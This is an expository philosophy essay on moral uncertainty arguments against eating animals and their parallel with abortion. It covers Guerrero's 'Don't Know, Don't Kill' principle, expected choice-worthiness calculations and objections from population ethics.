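# Moral uncertainty arguments against eating animals and their parallel with abortion

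## Background: killing when moral status is in doubt

Moral uncertainty arguments about killing are meant for people who are unsure whether a being they might kill matters morally. Philosophers have applied them mostly to eating animals and abortion. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) give an example of each in *Moral Uncertainty*, a book on how to act when one is unsure what morality requires. Harry is choosing between meat and a vegetarian dish for dinner. He would enjoy the meat more, and he thinks it unlikely that animals matter morally, but he is not sure. Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and considering an abortion. She thinks it unlikely that a fetus of that age has a right to life, but she is not sure either. Her alternative is to carry the pregnancy to term and give the child up for adoption, which would put her through the hardships of pregnancy, childbirth and separation from the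 child.

The argument that Harry should abstain starts from how people handle everyday risks. MacAskill and colleagues compare him to a driver who is tempted to speed round a blind corner. She will probably hit nobody, but she should still slow down, because arriving a little late is a much smaller loss than injuring a pedestrian. Similarly, if animals do not matter, Harry loses some pleasure by choosing the vegetarian dish, but if they do matter, he commits a grave wrong by eating the meat. Because wrongly eating meat is so much worse than needlessly avoiding it, abstaining can be the better choice even if he is fairly confident that eating meat is permissible.

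The same reasoning seems to apply to Isobel. If the fetus has no right to life, she bears a great burden for nothing by continuing the pregnancy. If it has one and she ends the pregnancy, she does something gravely wrong. Her burden is greater than Harry's, but so is the wrong she risks, and by a large margin, so it seems she too should abstain unless she is extremely confident that the fetus has no such right. Some people who like the argument about meat reject this conclusion about abortion. According to the parallel objection, they cannot do both, because whatever makes moral risk count against eating animals also makes it count against abortion, or against destroying embryos.

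The reasoning has roots in Catholic moral theology, but secular writers have also paired its conclusions about eating animals and abortion. *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty* (2012), a post by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists them one after the other in nearly the same words. Robert Jensen's essay *The Case for a Morality of Radical Caution* (Common Dreams, 2012) argues for vegetarianism as the cautious response to a question he could not settle. A friend who heard the argument early on pointed out that Jensen supported abortion rights, and asked whether the same approach would count against them.

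Philosophers also seem to react differently to the two cases. In *Abortion and Moral Risk*, Moller (2011) recalls presenting the argument to audiences from 2003 onwards and finding them consistently more hostile when the main example was abortion than when it was vegetarianism. This is one speaker's impression, and Moller leaves the cause of the difference open. The two arguments may differ in strength, or philosophers, most of whom are politically on the left, may find the conclusion about abortion harder to accept.

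### Status, uncertainty and risk

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that killing or harming it can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, whereas kicking a car wrongs at most the car's owner. People can also have reasons to treat a being well that don't depend on its moral status. Kant, for example, thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other humans.

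Some philosophers think that moral status comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* describes the highest degree, full moral status, as including a very strong presumption against killing, which even saving several others would not normally override. Most people grant full moral status to human adults and infants, but there is no such consensus about fetuses, or even about great apes.

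Harry's and Isobel's cases are harder to compare because moral status comes in degrees. Harry wonders whether animals matter at all, while Isobel wonders whether a fetus has a right to life, which is a much stronger status. A pig might matter enough to make hurting it wrong and still lack a right to life. Death might also be a smaller loss for a pig than for a person. The philosophers Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is not very bad for most animals. Someone can therefore accept that animals have moral status without accepting that killing one is comparable to murder.

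Moral uncertainty means not knowing which moral claims are true, even when one knows all the relevant facts. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice knows exactly what her £20 would do if she spent it on bed nets against malaria, but not whether it is morally permissible to spend it on a restaurant meal instead. Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts, such as whether a shrimp feels pain.

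Doubts about animals and fetuses usually mix factual and moral questions. Biologists may one day find out whether shrimp feel pain, but they can't determine by experiment how much that pain should count against a person's enjoyment. Moller similarly argues that no discovery about what a fetus is would show by itself that killing it is wrong, because people would still disagree about which kinds of being have full rights and whether killing a being with such rights is sometimes permissible.

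Moller argues that somebody can know all the facts and still be disastrously wrong about the morality. His example is John Newton, the slave-ship captain who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace" and later became an abolitionist. While Newton still worked in the trade, he was already religious and had seen how slavers treated their captives. On Moller's reading, he changed his mind because he came to see a significance in these facts that he had missed, not because he learned new ones.

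A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). If Harry's credence that eating meat is wrong is 0.1, he thinks it is nine times as likely to be permissible as wrong. *What If You Aren't Sure What's Moral?* (Howdle 2022) reports MacAskill's view that even a chance this small is enough reason to give up meat. Few people could put an exact number on their moral doubts, but MacAskill and colleagues think their framework does not depend on exact values.

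Moral risk is the chance that an act one thinks permissible is seriously wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes someone who has a credence of 0.49 that the members of some species matter morally, and who could benefit a human very slightly by harming those animals massively. The act is more likely than not to be permissible, but it still looks reckless because the possible wrong is so large and the possible gain so small.

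A pro tanto reason is one that has real weight but can be outweighed. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch is a reason to go, but having to take a child to hospital is a better reason not to. The argument from moral risk has a strong form, on which Harry and Isobel ought to abstain, all things considered, and a weak form, on which each of them has only a pro tanto reason to abstain. Moller defends only the weak form for abortion, though he thinks the reason is probably not feeble.

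### Wrongness, blame and law

Three questions about Harry and Isobel are easily confused: whether the act is wrong, whether the person is to blame for it, and whether the law should forbid it.

Under uncertainty, an act can be wrong given the facts without being wrong given what the agent knows. Frank Jackson illustrates this with Jill, a physician whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Given what she knows, she should plainly prescribe drug A, even though it is certain to be the wrong choice given the facts, since one of the other drugs is a complete cure.

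The argument about Harry concerns what he should choose given his beliefs. MacAskill and colleagues call one option more "appropriate" than another if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs would prefer it. If the argument works, Harry should order the salad even if animals do not in fact matter and a meat dinner is just as innocent.

Blame depends on the person's state of mind as well as on the act. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, imagines a president who wants only to do what is right. She consults a wide range of experts about a bill, deliberates for as long as she can, and signs it. The law does more harm than a veto would have, for reasons none of the experts could have anticipated. The president has acted wrongly by the utilitarian standard that Guerrero assumes for the example, but she is not to blame.

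Conversely, if Jill gambles on drug B and it turns out to be the cure, her patient gets the best possible result, but she still deserves blame for risking his life. Guerrero's rule about killing under doubt concerns blame, so a person can break it even if the animal had no moral status.

Philosophers disagree about how far ignorance excuses wrongdoing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* sets out a common first account, on which a person is blameworthy only if she is aware of what she is doing and of its moral significance, unless her ignorance is itself her fault. In Guerrero's example, a dogsitter pushes a heavy wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail because he has read Descartes and believes that animals feel no pain. His ignorance is his own fault, since he had magazines on his coffee table explaining at length that dogs do feel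 pain.

Careful people who reach the wrong moral view are a harder case. Harman (2019), in *Ethics is Hard! What Follows?*, begins by observing that smart, thoughtful people who try to live morally still go wrong. She has argued elsewhere that ignorance of basic moral principles does not excuse them. If she is right, Harry's sincere belief that animals do not matter would not excuse him if that belief is false.

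An act can be wrong without being something the law should ban. Breaking a promise to a friend is usually wrong, but few people want the police involved. Prohibition is even harder to justify when the case against an act rests on the risk that it is wrong, because the person who chooses caution may not be the one who bears the burden. Isobel would bear the burden of her own caution, but a legislator who votes to ban abortion out of caution places it on women. Moller notes that imposing such burdens would be deeply wrong if abortion is in fact permissible. The legislator therefore takes a moral risk by voting either way. A person could thus think that Isobel ought to continue her pregnancy, decline to blame her if she does not, and oppose any law that would force her to.

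### Possible answers to the parallel objection

Someone who accepts the argument for Harry but resists it for Isobel can reply by finding a difference between the two cases that affects how much the moral risk should count. An obvious candidate is how much each would have to give up. Isobel would give up months of her life and the use of her body, while Harry would give up a taste he likes. Guerrero relies on a difference of this kind when he observes that people more often have substantial moral reasons for an abortion than for killing an animal to eat it. Another candidate is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, which a pig has and an early embryo does not.

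A relevant difference could also support opposing abortion while eating meat. Someone who thinks a fetus is far more likely than a pig to have full moral status may accept the argument for Isobel and reject it for Harry. People who appeal to moral risk to oppose abortion but eat meat owe an explanation just as much as vegetarians who support abortion rights do.

The second possibility is to accept both conclusions, which can mean quite different things in practice. Ted Lockhart concluded in his 2000 book on moral uncertainty that in the vast majority of situations the reasonable choice is not to have an abortion. Under Moller's weaker conclusion, a woman could consistently agree that moral risk gives her a reason against abortion, judge that her circumstances outweigh that reason, and end the pregnancy.

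Others reject both. They treat the conclusion about abortion as evidence that at least one of the argument's premises is false, an inference called modus tollens, and then have to say which one. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden hold that a person's doubts about the facts affect what she ought to do, but her doubts about basic moral principles do not. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, whose proposal Howdle describes, would have people act on the moral view they are most confident in, which would let Harry eat his dinner and Isobel have her abortion. Gustafsson has since abandoned the proposal because it can recommend a series of choices that every moral view the person takes seriously ranks below some available alternative. Rejecting the argument from risk does not make either practice permissible. Someone may still think that eating meat is wrong because of what farmed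 animals suffer, or that abortion is wrong because it deprives the fetus of a future.

MacAskill and colleagues do not think either conclusion follows from doubt alone. In their view, a person must first work out how confident she is, or ought to be, in each of the competing moral views, and how wrong an act would be on one view compared with what is at stake on the others. Doubts about one moral question also affect what follows from doubts about another, so Harry cannot decide what to do about meat by considering only whether animals matter.

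## The rule "Don't Know, Don't Kill"

Guerrero came to his rule about killing through a dispute over when ignorance excuses. Most people accept that ignorance of the facts excuses a person unless it is her own fault, as the dogsitter's was. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defends the same principle for moral ignorance, as Michael Zimmerman had before him. Guerrero uses the name "Ignorance Thesis" for the claim that a person who acts from factual or moral ignorance is to blame for the act only if she is to blame for the ignorance.

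Rosen's main example is a Hittite lord who owned slaves more than three thousand years ago, when, according to Rosen, people took slavery for granted. Rosen argues that the lord was not to blame, because he could not have been expected to see that slavery was wrong. It seems unfair to blame a man for doing something if he believes, through no fault of his own, that he is entitled to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the thesis's drastic consequences. If a person is to blame for her ignorance, it must result from some earlier failure, such as not bothering to ask. But she is to blame for that failure only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or was to blame for not knowing. Blame must therefore trace back to something she did while believing it was wrong, all things considered. Few wrongs seem to start that way, so most ordinary blame would be a mistake.

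The thesis would also excuse many people who eat meat. Someone who has honestly tried and failed to work out whether pigs matter morally is not to blame for her ignorance, so she would not be to blame for killing a pig either. Guerrero argues that she can still be to blame for the killing.

### How much a person has to find out

Guerrero replies in part that Rosen excuses ignorance too easily. Guerrero imagines two people who each want to know whether an abandoned house is empty. One is counting the town's residents, and the other is about to demolish the house. Knocking and shouting through the door may be enough for the census taker, but the demolition worker should look in every room, perhaps twice. If both only knock and shout, and wrongly conclude that the house is empty, they have the same evidence, but only the demolition worker is to blame for her ignorance.

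Guerrero calls this view moral epistemic contextualism. It holds that how much a person must investigate a question depends on what she plans to do with the answer. On this view, the Hittite lord was probably to blame for his ignorance, because anyone who buys, beats and separates human beings should obviously ask whether this is permissible.

The duty to investigate has limits. In another of Guerrero's cases, a man's kitchen light has two switches. Whenever he uses the eastern one, two people in New York City have heart attacks, through a causal chain nobody could guess. He is not to blame for never having wondered whether it was wrong to turn on the light.

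None of this refutes the Ignorance Thesis, because if Guerrero is right, the lord's ignorance was his own fault. To refute it, Guerrero needs a case of someone who has investigated enough, remains ignorant, and is still to blame for what he does.

### Douglas and the pig

In Guerrero's example, Douglas is thinking of killing a healthy pig for dinner. He wonders whether the pig has significant moral status, meaning a status that would make it wrong to kill the pig in order to eat it. He thinks about this for some time and cannot decide. If he knew the pig had this status, he would not kill it. He likes the taste of pork, but he has plenty of other nutritious food that he would enjoy and that he knows is morally permissible to eat. He kills the pig and eats it. Guerrero stipulates that pigs do have significant moral status.

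Douglas acts from ignorance, because he would have acted differently had he known the truth. Guerrero also thinks that his ignorance is blameless. Whether pigs have this status is a much harder question than whether slavery is wrong, and Douglas made a reasonable effort to answer it. Yet he seems blameworthy for killing the pig. He knew that killing it might be seriously wrong and that he had not settled the question, and he had no strong reason to go ahead. He was knowingly taking a chance, unlike someone who has never doubted or who sincerely believes that pigs do not matter.

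A defender of the Ignorance Thesis could reply that Douglas should have thought harder, or waited until he had an answer. His ignorance would then be his own fault, and his case would not refute the thesis. But Douglas would still be to blame, so this reply does not help anyone who wants to defend what he did. They would have to argue instead that he had thought enough and was not to blame for killing the pig.

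### The parts of the rule

Guerrero supports his verdict on Douglas with a general principle, Don't Know, Don't Kill. If a person knows that she does not know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is to blame for killing it or having it killed, unless she believes that something of substantial moral significance compels her to do so.

He divides the principle into four components. The epistemic state is knowing that one does not know, and the fact in doubt is whether the organism has significant moral status. The action is killing the organism or having it killed. The justification is believing that something morally substantial compels the killing. Douglas breaks the rule because the first three components apply to him but he has no such belief.

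Guerrero mentions a numerical version of the epistemic component, which covers people whose credence that the organism has the status lies between 0.35 and 0.65. He prefers the wording without numbers because he sees no good reason for that much precision.

The action component does not obviously cover people who buy meat. Douglas kills the pig himself, and a farmer who pays a slaughterman has a pig killed, but a shopper who buys a packaged chop does neither in any direct sense, since the pig is already dead. Guerrero seems to read the component broadly, because he treats using paper and wooden tables as a possible breach of the rule where trees are concerned. Extending the rule from Douglas to ordinary shoppers requires a further claim, either about how buying meat contributes to killing or about taking part in a practice that kills. Guerrero sketches a claim of the second kind about driving.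 One person's car will not make the planet uninhabitable, but if everyone's driving together might do so, each driver has familiar moral grounds for not joining in.

### What it means to be compelled

Most disputes about particular cases will be about the justification component. It depends on what the person believes, so she can satisfy it even if she is mistaken. Guerrero considers somebody who thinks that losing one of her twenty cars is morally substantial. If her opinion were enough, she could excuse herself with a trivial reason, but if she had to be correct, people would be blameworthy for honest mistakes about hard questions. Guerrero instead requires her to have made a reasonable effort to consider whether the thing at stake really is morally substantial.

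Guerrero doesn't define "substantial" exactly. Deaths and serious harms count. Losing one of twenty cars, stubbing a toe and walking ten miles in the sun may all have some moral significance, but not enough to qualify. The reason must also be a moral one, because he thinks it inappropriate to let something without moral value outweigh something that may have a great deal of it.

The word "compelled" could refer to expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose Douglas thinks pigs are equally likely to have or lack significant moral status, and that killing a pig with that status would be a loss of 100 points. The expected loss is 0.5 × 100 = 50 points, so he would be compelled to kill the pig only if killing it brought a benefit of more than 50 points.

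Guerrero finds this reading interesting in theory but hard to use, because people seldom have such precise probabilities and values. It could also make the rule too strict. If killing a person counts as an enormous loss, then a fifty-fifty chance that an organism has a person's status outweighs almost any ordinary reason for killing it. Guerrero thinks this is the wrong result in some cases, including abortion. He objects similarly to Ted Lockhart's more general rule, which requires a person to estimate how likely each moral theory is to be true.

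Guerrero prefers an everyday reading of "compelled", on which a person believes she is compelled to kill if she thinks she has decisive moral reason, all things considered, to do so. If she must kill either an organism of unknown status or a human infant, she has decisive reason to kill the organism. Guerrero admits that it is hard to say much more in general about when a reason is decisive. His rule is therefore easier to apply than a calculation, but two careful people could apply it to the same case and disagree, and the rule would not settle their disagreement.

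It is also unclear why she must believe that she is required to kill, rather than merely permitted to. Guerrero replies that the difference will rarely matter, since he cannot easily think of a case in which a person may kill an organism of unknown status but does not have to. Self-defence seems to be such a case. If an animal of unknown status is about to injure a woman badly, she may presumably kill it, but she would do nothing wrong by accepting the injury. Guerrero lets people count their own interests as far as morality allows, so he could say that the balance of reasons favours killing the animal, but then "compelled" would mean something much weaker than it seems to.

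The pleasure of eating pork does not compel Douglas on either reading. Guerrero argues that the value of this pleasure is too small, and that Douglas himself doesn't think it is large, but he does not claim that it has no value, or even no moral value. Douglas would also enjoy the other food, so by skipping the pork he gives up only the difference in pleasure between the two meals. In a footnote, Guerrero considers someone who would enjoy nothing else. He thinks this person would ordinarily still be to blame, but allows that the enjoyment of eating some organism could in principle be important enough to justify killing it.

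### Blame when nothing was at stake

Guerrero would blame Douglas even if pigs had no moral status, because Douglas would still have taken a risk that, for all he knew, was serious. In that case, however, Douglas would not be a counterexample to the Ignorance Thesis, because his act would not be explained by ignorance of a truth about the pig's status.

People already judge other risks this way. A worker who demolishes a house without checking whether anyone is inside is to blame even if the house was empty. So is a driver who runs a stop light without knowing whether the way is clear, even if the crossing was deserted.

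The driver's uncertainty is empirical, however, while Douglas's may be purely moral. Weatherson (2014) separates the two cases on this basis in *Running Risks Morally*. He holds that someone who runs red lights is immoral even if she never hits anybody, because she endangers beings who matter. He thinks a person who eats meat may be acting wrongly if animals matter, but that the mere probability that they matter is no reason to condemn her.

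Weatherson is less sure that this answers Guerrero. In earlier presentations of the paper, he tried to extend his criticism to Guerrero's argument, but he came to doubt that he should. He allows that people have reason not to risk acting from a particular vice, such as cowardice, and thinks that Guerrero's argument may need only this. He also accepts that factual doubts about animals matter in the same way as other factual doubts. Someone who believes that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and who thinks that cows may well have souls, does wrong if she eats beef anyway. Weatherson's objection therefore applies if Douglas knows everything about the pig's mind and is unsure only how much such a mind matters, but it has little force if he is unsure what the pig can feel or understand.

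Guerrero also argues that several moral theories would support the rule as a guide for people who lack information. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their consequences for welfare, might find that following it produces better results than judging each case separately, though he concedes that this depends on facts he does not try to establish. Virtue ethicists could say that a good person avoids needless risks to things of value. Contractualists, who ask which rules nobody could reasonably reject, might accept it because it makes an exception for anyone with a compelling moral reason to kill.

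Guerrero himself raises a difficulty for the contractualist argument: if animals are not parties to the agreement, people who like meat may have good reason to reject a rule protecting animals. He replies that humans could need the rule too, for instance if they fell into a coma and others doubted whether they still had moral status. This gives people a reason to want protection for humans in comas, but not yet a reason to extend it to pigs.

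In the last argument, Guerrero asks the reader to imagine being in the pig's place. Rational, sentient extraterrestrials come to Earth. They cannot communicate with humans in any rich way, and humans may seem to them much as pigs seem to humans. They know that they do not know whether humans have significant moral status. People would certainly want these visitors to follow Don't Know, Don't Kill, and it also seems that the visitors should. If so, Guerrero suggests, people should follow it when they are unsure about the moral status of other creatures.

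The example makes it hard to dismiss the victim's side of the question, but it supports the full rule less well. Readers already know that humans matter, so they may condemn the extraterrestrials because killing humans is in fact terrible, not because killing under doubt is always blameworthy. A better test would be a visitor who scrapes a lichen off a rock for fun while unsure whether lichens matter, since readers are confident that they don't. Many people would find it much harder to blame this visitor, although she has broken the same rule.

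### Trees, bacteria and bricks

Guerrero gives a more everyday case of this kind, in which a woman is 95% sure that individual trees do not have significant moral status. She admits that she could be wrong, so she knows that she does not know whether they do. She uses paper and has wooden floors and tables, though no significant moral reason compels her to. The rule as Guerrero first states it appears to make her blameworthy many times a day.

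He offers a weaker version, "Pretty Uncertain, Don't Kill", which covers only people who know they are quite unsure, say less than 0.8 confident. The woman's confidence about trees is 0.95, so she may keep her tables. The threshold addresses the complaint that the original rule requires certainty, which hardly anyone has on any moral question.

The weaker rule also permits many people to eat meat. Someone who is 90% sure that pigs lack significant moral status could kill one for dinner without breaking it. The original rule applies to Harry because he knows he is not certain that animals don't matter. The weaker one may not, since he thought it unlikely that they do. William MacAskill, by contrast, thinks a one-in-ten chance of serious wrongdoing is enough reason to give up meat. A person who adopts the threshold because of the furniture example therefore gives up part of the case against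 eating animals.

The weaker rule also needs rewording. Read literally, it does not apply to a woman who kills a pig while 90% sure that pigs have significant moral status, because she is not very uncertain. Guerrero surely does not mean to excuse her. The threshold should apply to a person's confidence that the organism lacks this status, so that the rule covers everyone who is less than 80% sure of this.

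Guerrero acknowledges that any exact line will be open to dispute. The number 0.8 is only an illustration, and his own discussion of driving suggests that no single number will do. He considers a parallel rule, "Don't Know, Don't Drive", and says that someone who is at most 0.8 confident that she will hit nobody should not be driving. But a driver who is 0.85 confident should not be driving either, since she thinks she has a 15% chance of hitting somebody. How sure a person needs to be depends on how bad the mistake would be and how much she would lose by holding back, and a fixed threshold reflects neither.

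The threshold also doesn't help with people whose doubts are strong and unusual. Guerrero imagines a hyper-vigilant person who is unsure whether bacteria, viruses, bricks and trucks have significant moral status. Bricks aren't alive, so he adds a matching principle, "Don't Know, Don't Destroy". This person's confidence that bricks don't matter is well below 0.8, yet it seems absurd to blame her for knocking down a garden wall.

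Guerrero accepts much of this result and tries to make it less strange. Because the rule concerns blame, it does not imply that destroying bricks is objectively wrong. But someone who really thinks that bricks might matter as much as people do, and smashes one for no good reason, is ignoring moral reasons that she believes may be present. Guerrero sees this as a moral failing whether or not bricks matter. Similarly, a shopper who is unsure whether trees matter morally, but sure that plastic does not, should find it easy to choose a plastic bag over a paper one, other things being equal.

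The exception for compelling reasons also makes the rule less demanding for her than it first appears. If she needs antibiotics, her health is a substantial moral reason to kill the bacteria. If she denied that her health mattered at all, the rule would seem to forbid her the medicine. Guerrero answers that she would then be so hard to understand that she might not meet the ordinary sanity conditions for blame.

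He adds that other people's reactions will depend on how reasonable they find her doubts. It may seem reasonable to be unsure about pigs, dogs, octopuses, turkeys or fetuses, but unreasonable to be unsure about rocks, carrots or vitamins. Most readers probably agree, but the rule contains no test of whether a doubt is reasonable. If Guerrero added one, people would first have to agree on which beings are serious candidates for moral status. Someone who finds it obvious that pigs do not matter could then say that Douglas's doubts are as unreasonable as doubts about carrots, and the rule could not show that he was mistaken. Without a test, Guerrero must still blame the person with the bricks.

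### People who have no doubts

The rule applies only to people who know that they are uncertain. A farmer who has never wondered whether pigs matter does not break it when he kills one, and neither does a philosopher who has studied the question and feels certain that they don't. Guerrero considers an objection on Rosen's behalf, that these are the interesting cases and that Rosen never had people like Douglas in mind. The Ignorance Thesis could then still hold for people who don't know that they are ignorant. Guerrero concedes that this narrower thesis may be true.

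On Guerrero's view about the duty to investigate, people usually can't avoid blame by not thinking about pigs at all. Killing is a serious act that raises an obvious moral question, so a person who never asks it is usually to blame for not asking. Douglas, who took the question seriously, is to blame under Don't Know, Don't Kill. The rule doesn't cover the farmer, who ignored the question, but he is also to blame for the killing because his ignorance is culpable.

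The philosopher who is certain is harder to blame. If she has considered the arguments carefully and still believes, falsely, that pigs do not matter, she resembles the president who consulted every expert and signed a harmful law. Guerrero expects such people to be rare, because the duty to investigate is demanding when so much is at stake. But he also calls the moral status of pigs a difficult question, and careful people reach opposite answers to such questions. So on his account, some people who kill animals with a clear conscience may be blameless even if what they do is gravely wrong.

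## The expected-value argument for vegetarianism

Guerrero's rule does not apply to a philosopher who is certain that pigs do not matter, and its weaker version does not apply to a diner who is 90% sure that they don't. The second form of the argument from moral risk has no such cut-off. It weighs the chance that an act is wrong, and how bad the wrong would be, against what a person would lose by not doing it.

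The argument rests on a comparison between Harry and the driver at the blind corner, whom MacAskill and colleagues call Julia. The chance that animals matter corresponds to the chance of a pedestrian, and a less enjoyable dinner to a late arrival. If Julia should slow down, it seems Harry should order the vegetarian dish.

This step assumes that people should treat moral doubts the same way as factual ones. Tarsney (2017) defends a version of this assumption in *Rationality and Moral Risk*. He argues that what it is rational for a person to do depends on her beliefs about the value of her options, including her moral doubts. Weatherson rejects the assumption. According to a review of his book *Normative Externalism* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he grants that his view treats the two kinds of doubt differently and argues that this is not a problem. If he is right, the calculations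 below apply only to Harry's factual doubts.

### Expected choice-worthiness

An option's choice-worthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, which can differ between moral views. To find an option's expected choice-worthiness, a person multiplies the choice-worthiness each view gives it by her credence in that view, and adds up the results. She should choose the option with the highest total. MacAskill and colleagues count reasons of every kind, including self-interest, so the sum includes Harry's enjoyment of the meat.

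A simple test for Harry follows from this definition. Set the vegetarian meal at zero on every view, so that the figures for the meat show how much better or worse it is. Let *c* be the value of the extra enjoyment. Harry has credence *p* in a view on which eating the meat is a wrong of size *W*. He may also have credence *q* in a view on which buying it does some good, of size *G*. On the remaining views, nothing moral depends on his choice. The expected choice-worthiness of the meat is then

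*p*(*c* − *W*) + *q*(*c* + *G*) + (1 − *p* − *q*)*c* = *c* + *qG* − *pW*.

The vegetarian meal is the better choice when this total is below zero, which means when

*pW* > *c* + *qG*.

In words, Harry should abstain when his credence that eating meat is wrong, multiplied by how wrong it would be, is greater than what he gives up by abstaining plus any moral risk in abstaining. Abstaining can carry a moral risk because, if buying meat does good, Harry fails to do that good when he orders the salad.

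Suppose, for illustration, that Harry has a credence of 10% that eating the meat is a wrong of size 100, that the extra pleasure is worth 2, and that he sees no moral risk in abstaining. The expected wrong of eating it is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is greater than the pleasure, so abstaining has the higher expected value. Harry would have to be more than 98% sure that eating meat is permissible for the pleasure to justify ordering it.

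The result depends heavily on how large the wrong is compared with the pleasure. The 80,000 Hours post describes killing an animal, if it is wrong, as "in the same ballpark as murder", which would make the wrong far more than fifty times as important as a nicer dinner. Someone who thinks death is a small loss for a pig might put the wrong at 15 instead. With a credence of 10%, the expected wrong is 1.5, so Harry may order the meat.

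The argument also depends on Harry's credence. Someone who is completely certain that animals do not matter has no reason under this test to abstain from meat. Tarsney argues that people should rarely be so sure of their moral views. Intelligent and well-meaning people still disagree about basic moral questions after centuries of debate, and earlier societies accepted slavery and the abandonment of unwanted infants. Psychologists have also found that people are overconfident about factual questions. When asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, most people give ranges that miss it much more than 10% of the time. Nobody can check moral judgments against known answers, so Tarsney has to extend this finding to ethics by analogy. His reasons count strongly against certainty, but they do not show whether Harry's credence should be 10% or 1%.

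### Lockhart's rule and the dominance argument

Ted Lockhart's 2000 book starts from the simpler rule that one should choose the act one is most confident is morally permissible. Lockhart did not discuss meat, but the rule seems to favour vegetarianism. If Harry is certain that the vegetarian dish is permissible and only 90% sure that the meat dish is, he should order the vegetarian dish.

This rule doesn't account for how serious each possible wrong would be. Suppose Harry is at a friend's house and has a 15% credence that refusing the meat would be a trivial wrong, of size 1, because it would slight the cook. The meat is then 90% likely to be permissible and the vegetarian dish only 85% likely, so under the rule he should eat the meat. Under the expected-value test he should still abstain, by 10 to 2.15, because the possible slight is so minor. The rule also works badly for Jill, the physician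 with three drugs, if "permissible" means best given the facts. It favors the two drugs that might kill her patient, because each has an even chance of being the right choice and the safe drug has none.

Lockhart later amended the rule. According to Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Lockhart's main argument concludes that we should maximise expected moral rightness. This rule takes into account how serious a wrong is, so it comes much closer to the test above.

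Another version of the argument doesn't require numbers for credences or for how serious the wrongs are. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every view a person takes seriously, and better on at least one. Moller observes that "avoiding meat doesn't seem to be forbidden by any view", whereas some views forbid eating it. If abstaining from meat is certainly permissible and eating it may not be, abstaining seems to dominate.

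MacAskill and colleagues reply that this argument almost never applies once all of a person's reasons are counted. If animals do not matter, Harry has no moral reason to avoid the meat and a self-interested reason to eat it, so eating it is the better choice. A defender could count only moral reasons, but then the faintest moral doubt would outweigh any personal benefit. Somebody who saw a one-in-a-billion chance that eating carrots is wrong, and no chance that eating peas is, would have to give up carrots however much she liked them. The expected-value version avoids this result because it weighs the doubt against what she would give up.

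### Animals that would not otherwise exist

MacAskill presented the argument about meat without reservations in a 2012 post. In a 2019 article with the same title, he argued that philosophers had been too simplistic in drawing practical conclusions from moral uncertainty. One of his main objections is that avoiding meat also carries moral risks.

Buying meat increases demand for it, which gives farmers a reason to raise and kill more animals. Those animals would not have lived if people had bought less meat. MacAskill and colleagues think cows, sheep, pigs and humanely raised chickens appear to have moderately happy lives. If it is good to bring happy animals into existence, buying their meat may do good, and on some views not buying it may even be wrong.

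Suppose Harry has 15% credence in a view on which buying the meat does good worth 60. His other figures stay the same.

| View | Credence | Meat | Vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the meat is a serious wrong | 10% | 2 − 100 = −98 | 0 |
| Buying the meat does good | 15% | 2 + 60 = 62 | 0 |
| Nothing moral is at stake | 75% | 2 | 0 |
| Expected choice-worthiness | | 1 | 0 |

The possible good adds 0.15 × 60 = 9 to the 2 for pleasure, so buying would now win by 11 to 10. If Harry's credence in the new view were 13% instead of 15%, abstaining would win by 10 to 9.8. Nobody can measure their moral credences this finely, so Harry could not be confident of either answer.

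Whether happy animals count in favour of buying meat depends on population ethics, the study of how to value bringing new beings into existence. On the total view, adding a life is good if the life is better than a neutral one. On critical-level views, adding a life is good only if its welfare is above some higher level, and bad if its welfare is below that level. Suppose someone gives equal credence to the total view and a view with a critical level of 10, and a cow's lifetime welfare is 7. Adding the cow is worth 7 on the total view and −3 on the other, so adding it has an expected value of 2. Adding a cow with a welfare of 4 would have an expected value of −1, even though its life is better than neutral.

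Moral uncertainty also affects how a person should assess a life that contains both pleasure and suffering. MacAskill and colleagues argue that a morally uncertain person should give more weight to relieving suffering than to promoting happiness, because relieving suffering matters more on some plausible views and less on no reasonable view. If so, she should be slower than a classical utilitarian to count a farm animal's life as good on balance.

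Many people will also doubt that a good life can excuse the killing that ends it. Parents who had a child only in order to kill it at twenty could not defend themselves by pointing out that it had enjoyed twenty good years. Someone who thinks animals have a right to life can say the same about a happy cow. MacAskill and colleagues allow for such views, including the view that people should not be complicit in wrongdoing even if their choices make no difference to the outcome. They claim only that the answer depends on how plausible a person finds each view.

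Defenders of the argument can reply by restricting it to animals with bad lives, such as factory-farmed chickens. If these animals' lives are not worth living, a view on which adding good lives matters also counts against buying their meat. In Harry's example, the possible good of 60 might become a harm of 60, and the comparison would favor abstaining by 19 to 2. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the argument is "basically right" for factory-farmed chicken on almost any reasonable moral view. They add that it still depends on a judgment about which lives are worth living, since it is not wholly unreasonable to think that even these chickens' lives are.

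The restricted argument is an argument against factory farming rather than for vegetarianism. It is compatible with Daily Philosophy's *Still Against Veganism*, which calls for an end to factory-style meat production but claims that animals on humane farms have better lives than wild animals or pets.

### Money that could go to charity

MacAskill and colleagues also consider the time and money people spend on avoiding meat. If people have strong duties to help the global poor, as Peter Singer argues, these resources could have gone to saving lives. They cite a 2016 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that about $3,200 does as much good as saving a life in a poor country. A vegetarian diet that cost an extra $1.53 a week would use up that amount over forty years.

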